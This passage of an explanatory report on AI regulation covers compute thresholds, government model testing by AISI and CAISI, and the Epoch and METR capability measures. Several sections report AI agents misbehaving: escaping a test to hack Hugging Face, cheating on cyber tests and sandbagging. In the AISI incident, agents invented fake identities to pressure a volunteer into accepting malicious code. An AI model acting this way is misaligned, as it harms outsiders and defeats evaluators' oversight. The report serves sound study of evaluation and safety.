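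California's law applies to developers, but one of its main duties, publishing a transparency report, depends on the compute used to train each model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and the National Law Review explains that the most demanding duties fall on this group. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially changed model above 10^26. If Anthropic has trained one model above that threshold, it is a frontier developer, but it could release another at 8 × 10^25 without a report. A rival that kept all its models below 10^26 would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

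This gap was partly deliberate. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Biden's order also applied its reporting requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the requirement would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models even if President Trump had not revoked the order.

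Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, although it cannot see their figures. Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, which is somewhat reassuring. But at a sixfold rate of improvement, the lower threshold would be as outdated in 15 months as the present one is now.

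McCandlish also blamed the present compute threshold for leaving a serious incident outside the rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but Mission Local's account suggests that the reason was the type of incident rather than the compute threshold. The law requires reports only of certain kinds of incident outside an evaluation, such as those that cause death or injury, so a lower compute threshold might have made no difference.

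California may come to rely less on compute. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies.

### Regulation after pretraining

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws relied too heavily on the size of training runs. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, so officials knew whom to watch and could leave everyone else alone. Caputo thought this might soon change because developers were running short of text. One estimate put the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already trained on about 15 trillion. Companies were also reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs.

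If larger training runs stopped producing better models, many more companies could catch up with the leaders as chips became cheaper. Caputo calls the level they would reach the "pretraining frontier". Developers would turn to reasoning, synthetic data and automated research to get beyond it. Regulators would then have to watch more companies and would find it harder to predict what each might produce.

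Caputo suggests that governments require more disclosure and build their own expertise. If officials cannot follow every company, they could supervise similar models as a group or follow the main sources of progress, such as a new way of training models to reason. They could also regulate a scarce resource other than compute, for example through a law that applies to any company that trains a model on certain sensitive biological data. Caputo doubts that data could fully replace compute as a trigger for regulation, since developers can now generate some of their own.

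Kaplan's charts show that pretraining has continued to improve, with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models getting better at predicting text. But Caputo was right that the size of a training run would become a poorer guide to a model's ability. McCandlish still regards compute as an essential part of AI research. Developers use it for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a company's total computing power may be a better sign of where progress will come from than the compute behind any one model.

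### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of danger. They would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what safeguards the model needed. Officials could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided they could lift any that the tests showed were unnecessary.

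Tests of ability and the number of people who use a model are better guides to risk than training compute, but nobody can run the tests before the model exists or count its users before release. Testing every model would also cost far more than adding up operations. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. If the link became too weak, they would add other criteria, such as a large number of users.

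The argument is strong, but it depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold is too low, some developers will have to notify the government and test harmless models. Setting it too high is worse, because a dangerous model may never reach the testing stage, where the mistake could be caught. A first filter should therefore sit well below the frontier. Anthropic's disclosure shows that 10^26 is no longer well below it, but 10^25 probably still catches most leading models.

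A low threshold creates more work for regulators. If Kumar and Manning are right, the EU could have hundreds of models to oversee by 2028. The EU could ask every developer above the threshold for a short notification and reserve full testing for the models that seem most capable. A revenue test like California's would also reduce the number of models to oversee but, like a spending rule, would miss small companies with powerful models.

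The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has "high impact capabilities". To do so, officials first have to find out that the model exists and what it can do. Caputo doubts that the EU AI Office has enough staff to look everywhere, and expects it to rely on the compute threshold more than the law intended.

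## Tests that governments run on AI models

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but someone has to test those models to find out what they can do. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models since November 2023, and its publications describe in some detail how a government tests them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers first choose a model and get access to it. In October 2024 AISI said it was focusing on models likely to match or surpass the best available. Any customer can use a released model through its public interface, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. But released models usually have safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a cyberattack, the tester still does not know what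 the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Developers therefore sometimes give AISI an early version before release, or a version with reduced safeguards, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The testers also need tasks. In a common kind of cyber test called "capture the flag", the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a computer with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. The flag is the same on every attempt (AISI, 2024), so a program can mark the answer. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. In one of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines.

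A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Testers also decide how many tokens the model may use on each attempt. The choice of scaffold and token limit is a large part of elicitation and can change the result considerably. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the model needed about 13% of the tokens it had needed with a basic scaffold.

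A model's score is easier to interpret alongside a human score. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber tasks, it asks experts to estimate how long each would take a skilled person. If those estimates are wrong, any claim about how long a cyber task a model can complete will also be wrong.

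For the Trends Report, each model usually attempted each task 10 times. AISI calculated the share of successes on each task and averaged those shares. It then worked out a standard error, which indicates how far the average might move if the testers had written different tasks of the same kind:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates. If *s* is 0.4, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 70 tasks and 14 points for eight. AISI uses one set of 70 cyber tasks in which only eight are at expert level, so a small gain on those eight is weak evidence of improvement at expert-level hacking in general.

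An average success rate can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a criminal may need only one success. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. A law that uses a success rate as its threshold should therefore state how many attempts the model gets.

Some answers, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, can't be checked against a single correct answer. AISI uses other language models to grade such answers from 1 to 10, and it has tried some of the plans in a laboratory to check the grades.

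Finally, the testers report their results, which the developer can use to repair its safeguards and officials can use to prepare for new risks. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report then gave the public combined results without naming models or companies. Lawmakers can use anonymous results to help revise a threshold, but not to show that a particular company has crossed one. Many of AISI's 2026 publications do name the models.

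### What AISI has found

The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Success rates rose steeply in several areas:

| Kind of task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Cyber tasks for someone early in a security career | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
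| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

On biology questions, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% against 38%. In a more practical study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a virology experiment. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, that would mean 54% of the AI group did. This kind of study is more useful to a regulator than a quiz because it measures how much the model adds to what people could already do.

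AISI also tests safeguards and has found a way around them in every system it has examined, though this is getting harder for some models. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Protections in other areas, and in other companies' models, were often much weaker.

The Trends Report estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that it was doubling every few months, and at an increasing pace. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

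AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

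The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had some advantages a real attacker would not have. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC nevertheless urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

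### How far open-weight models trail

When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up the ability to monitor users, add filters or withdraw the model. Governments therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed ones. AISI estimates the delay by pairing an open-weight model with a closed model that has a similar score and comparing their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On another test,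 The Last Ones, where each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro was behind the frontier varied with the test. On the short tasks it was five months behind. On The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity even then, so V4 Pro must have been more than seven months behind. CAISI, as the American testing centre was still called, had also compared V4 Pro with other models on a suite of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind.

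| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |

A regulator estimating how long it has to prepare for AI-assisted hacking should probably give more weight to The Last Ones than to short tasks, because a real attack also requires many steps in a row. However, AISI treats comparisons on ranges like this one as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and many short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that got stuck lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

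All of these estimates are backward-looking. When AISI published its results, no open-weight model it had tested had matched Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026. If the first to do so appeared in February 2027, the gap for that level of ability would be 10 months. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest advances.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They measured how far it and other models got towards exploiting 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored well below them but above GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

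A model's price also affects how dangerous it is. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one Opus run, although repeated attempts would not help with a step that the model can never complete.

### American comparisons and a new test platform

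In 2025, CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the Chinese models behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Only performance, and perhaps security, would help a regulator decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Cost and adoption matter more for trade policy, or for estimating how many people a dangerous model might reach.

The Trump administration had ordered the comparison. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A government that wants its own companies to win has an interest in the result, as the companies do, so outsiders need enough detail to check the comparison. That interest does not make the results wrong, and the 2026 evaluation was more favourable to China. In it, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese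 model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July 2026 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a separate programme called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will grade models in selected areas on data that is not available elsewhere. NIST calls the system a "sequestered testbed", meaning that developers have no access to the test material. The approach resembles NIST's work on facial recognition, which Whittlestone and Clark had recommended as a template for measuring AI. The programme should make scores more trustworthy in the areas it covers.

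### What government tests add, and what they leave out

Anyone can run a public benchmark, but only on models they can use. A government with early access can test a model while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Governments can keep their test tasks private, which makes the answers less likely to be in a model's training data. AISI wrote its own biology and chemistry questions, more than 280 in each subject, and keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret. Governments can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, which universities and private testers usually lack. However, outsiders cannot judge the quality of tasks that are kept secret.

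Government tests have the limit that Bengio and colleagues described. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as establishing a lower bound on capability. A model that succeeds on a test may also do worse in a different setting. If it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, it will probably solve a similar share of new tasks of the same kind, but its success rate against a well-defended bank could be far lower.

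Showing that a model has an ability can be much cheaper than looking for evidence that it lacks one. A single $50 run could have shown that GPT-6.2 Astra was able to beat Zero Energy. Testers would have to keep trying with better tools and larger budgets to establish with any confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could not beat it.

Tests of a finished model also show little about how its developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst accidents could happen inside AI companies long before release. Its main example is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in summer 2026, because tests of the final model could not have caught the problem. Apollo, a private testing organisation, wants outside testers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this itself, so it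 has a stake in the proposal, but the example supports its case.

### Too little effort, too little time, and tests that are too easy

The scaffold experiment showed that two weeks of work could add nearly 10 percentage points to a model's score. Testers who get a model one week before its release do not have time for that work. They may also be unable to train the model further, as a determined attacker with an open-weight model could. AISI acknowledges that it often lacks the access needed for further training, does not give models the largest possible computing budgets, and does not always build a scaffold for each model. It therefore expects that it may underestimate what models can do.

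In 2026 AISI found that raising the computing budget for tests changed both how capable models looked and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. A rule tied to the speed of progress could therefore tighten or relax because testers had changed their budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quoted the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Officials could test each new model twice, once on the old budget to keep the results comparable and once on a much larger one to look for danger.

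Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Experts had spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The test can still show whether a new model has reached the level of GPT-6 Astra. But a model far better than GPT-6.2 Astra would also succeed every time, so the success rate can no longer measure progress at the frontier.

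The Last Ones was more informative in this respect because AISI counted how many of its 32 steps each model completed and could track the increase from one model to the next. A government that wants to follow a trend needs tests like this, with many levels of difficulty, and has to start building the next test before models complete the current one.

### Cheating and recognising a test

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating on cyber tests had cheated. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it either falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. When AISI asked the models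 afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

If the runs were independent, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but the differences among OpenAI's models could be. For a regulator, the ranking matters less than the effect on test scores. A model that finds the flag by cheating can get credit for a skill it does not have. But if testers throw out every such run, they may miss a model that could also have solved the task without cheating. They have to read the records of what the model did, or search them with software, before they can trust the score.

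A model might also do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This would be particularly harmful if a high score triggered a legal duty or delayed a release. Models can sandbag when told to. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model saying it intended to underperform. In a few cases, however, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied mainly on what the models had written while working, so it could have missed sandbagging they didn't write about. AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

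Preventing models from recognising tests is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside an isolated test system, despite measures intended to prevent this. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability, because a model that recognises the test might behave well only while it lasts. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the test.

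### The incident that made AISI pause

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times with the developers' cyber filters switched off. The agents had access to the open internet so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

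AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, reported that agents had taken action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute was surprised by how serious the behaviour was, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported.

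Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs faulty instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. However, the same behaviour also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It had accepted these risks with earlier models and did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved.

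Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly and require testers to justify it each time. It would add live monitoring that could block actions outside the task. Testers would also design each evaluation assuming that a model might exceed its instructions, and would check that the task had a permitted solution. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made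 these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most testing.

The pause lasted about two months, a long time when the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months. A trend-tracking rule that depended only on AISI's tests would have had to use old results for its most dangerous category. A second qualified tester would reduce that problem, unless both testers used the same faulty setup.

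The new controls could make some tests less realistic, since real attackers have unrestricted internet access. AISI is trying to keep enough realism for the results to be useful. It can also study dangerous behaviour in simulations, where no outsider can get hurt. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a model that detects a simulation may behave differently than it would on the open internet.

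## Independent indices and forecasts of AI capability

Government tests concentrate on a few dangerous abilities, but officials also need to know how fast AI in general is improving to judge whether a threshold is out of date. The two best-known measures of overall progress come from private organisations. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

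### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark seldom stays difficult long enough to show a trend. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, which left later models little room to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, so harder tests can continue to measure progress as older ones become too easy.

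Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α*, the slope, is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who took different exams.

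Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 170 |

Suppose we define model A's capability as 130. A scored 50% on the easier test, so that test's difficulty is also 130. Model B scored 88% on the same test, which by the formula puts B 20 points above it, at 150. B scored 27% on the harder test, so that test is 10 points above B, at 160. Model C scored 73% on the harder test, which puts C 10 points above it, at 170. A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared because B took both tests. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easier test and that A would score 5% on the harder one.

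Epoch AI's software estimates all model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes at the same time, and gives a range of plausible values for each model. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, one of the index's main benefits is that it allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

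Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI distinguishes similar models well, but models soon score near its maximum.

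The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis compares the index to IQ because statistical assumptions determine the distance between scores in both.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. About a week later Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. In September it had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, so the record was roughly five months ahead of the trend.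 Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, hoped that it would reveal this kind of acceleration, which could be a sign that AI was automating AI research.

A single score can hide large differences between models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single kind of difficulty cannot explain. It rebuilds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with four separate skills. Two models with an ECI of 160 might differ considerably at hacking, and a model's ECI could rise because it got better at mathematics.

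### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability by the time a person would need to do the same tasks, a unit that anyone can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times.

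METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, doubling from one hour to two counts as much as doubling from two to four.

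Suppose a model completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Two hours is one doubling from each, so the curve crosses 50% there and the model's 50% horizon is two hours. The slope is 1, and the whole curve looks like this:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 hours | 12% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 46 minutes. A regulator worried about an attack that needs only one success might choose the 50% horizon, or an even lower success rate. Someone deciding whether a company could leave its research to AI would care more about reliability.

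METR's formula closely resembles Epoch AI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human performance, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI models. This makes METR's results easier to picture, but they depend on how well the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

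METR times people who are new to each project. Someone who knows the project well would probably finish sooner, so a task that METR rates at two hours may take an established employee less time. METR also expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously from those in software.

### What the trackers showed about GPT-5

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. On LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's o3, from April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and that xAI's Grok 4 had since raised the record to 1 hour 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months over the long run. At that pace, o3's horizon would have grown to about 2 hours 13 minutes by early August, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* used METR's trend line instead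 and counted GPT-5 among several models that had reached the predicted length one to three months early.

The result looks worse against a steeper trend. The most recent models had been improving faster than the seven-month average, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. Had the time horizon doubled every four months from o3, it would have reached about 2 hours 54 minutes by GPT-5. GPT-5 fell even further below the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. One commenter replying to tdo read that forecast as an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

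Epoch AI had not yet launched the ECI in August, and it based its favourable verdict on a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4, which was more than two years old. The uncertainty in GPT-5's ECI score cannot be used to settle the matter now, because Epoch AI defines that score as 150.

Much of the press coverage compared GPT-5 with people's expectations or with the models they were already using. Its time horizon was only about 25% longer than that of Grok 4, released a month earlier. Frequent releases make each improvement look small even when the total over a year is large.

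By December METR had measured a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice GPT-5's. An official who had relaxed a rule in August because of the headlines would have regretted it by then. But METR's figure for GPT-5 was not precise enough to show whether horizons were doubling every four months or every seven, and it took several more releases to find out.

### METR's November 2026 update

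In early 2026 METR began to run out of sufficiently hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks, its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or much longer. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

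On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they double every seven months.

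Checking long tasks against human performance takes a lot of skilled work. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours, and METR needs many such tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks. In the November update, most human times are still estimates. If experts guess that a task takes 40 hours and it actually takes 20, a model's horizon may look up to twice as long as it is.

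Progress is also hard to measure on the many important tasks that have no answer a computer can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve their models at coding and mathematics, where automatic marking is easy, so tests made up of such tasks may exaggerate progress elsewhere. METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged how useful the designs were. They found none good enough to use, but Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

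METR has only a few judgement-heavy tasks, so it cannot say how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, whose team had found GPT-5 mid-tier, welcomed the new tasks but said that researchers needed to do much more.

Measuring how much time AI saves is also becoming harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates comparisons of how long a task takes with and without AI.

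### How far the horizon can be trusted

METR treats its estimates of how long tasks take people as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those estimates included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.

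When progress is fast, even an error of that size has a limited effect on timing. Suppose a duty applies once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would make the duty apply about four months too early or too late. A delay that long could still mean missing an important release.

The steady doubling time helps rules tied to the speed of progress, like the one Mehta proposed, but a stable number can still be a poor measure of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,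 though both are tenfold increases. They suggest that anyone using time horizons also check charts of AI difficulty against human time, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

The most serious criticism is that horizon estimates overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the estimates implied.

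For those estimates, Naam used figures that others had extrapolated from ECI scores, not METR's own measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that employees may give AI tasks that nobody could complete. Still, METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work and that models do worse on messy tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

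Different dangers call for different measurements. An AI can check whether it has broken into a computer, and METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, so they are probably a reasonable guide to AI's hacking ability. They are less useful for predicting when AI could run a company or choose its own research projects.

### Setting thresholds with forecasts

AI models' time horizons double in less time than it takes to pass a law. Legislators who want a law to suit the models that exist in two years have to rely on a forecast, even if it is only an assumption that little will change.

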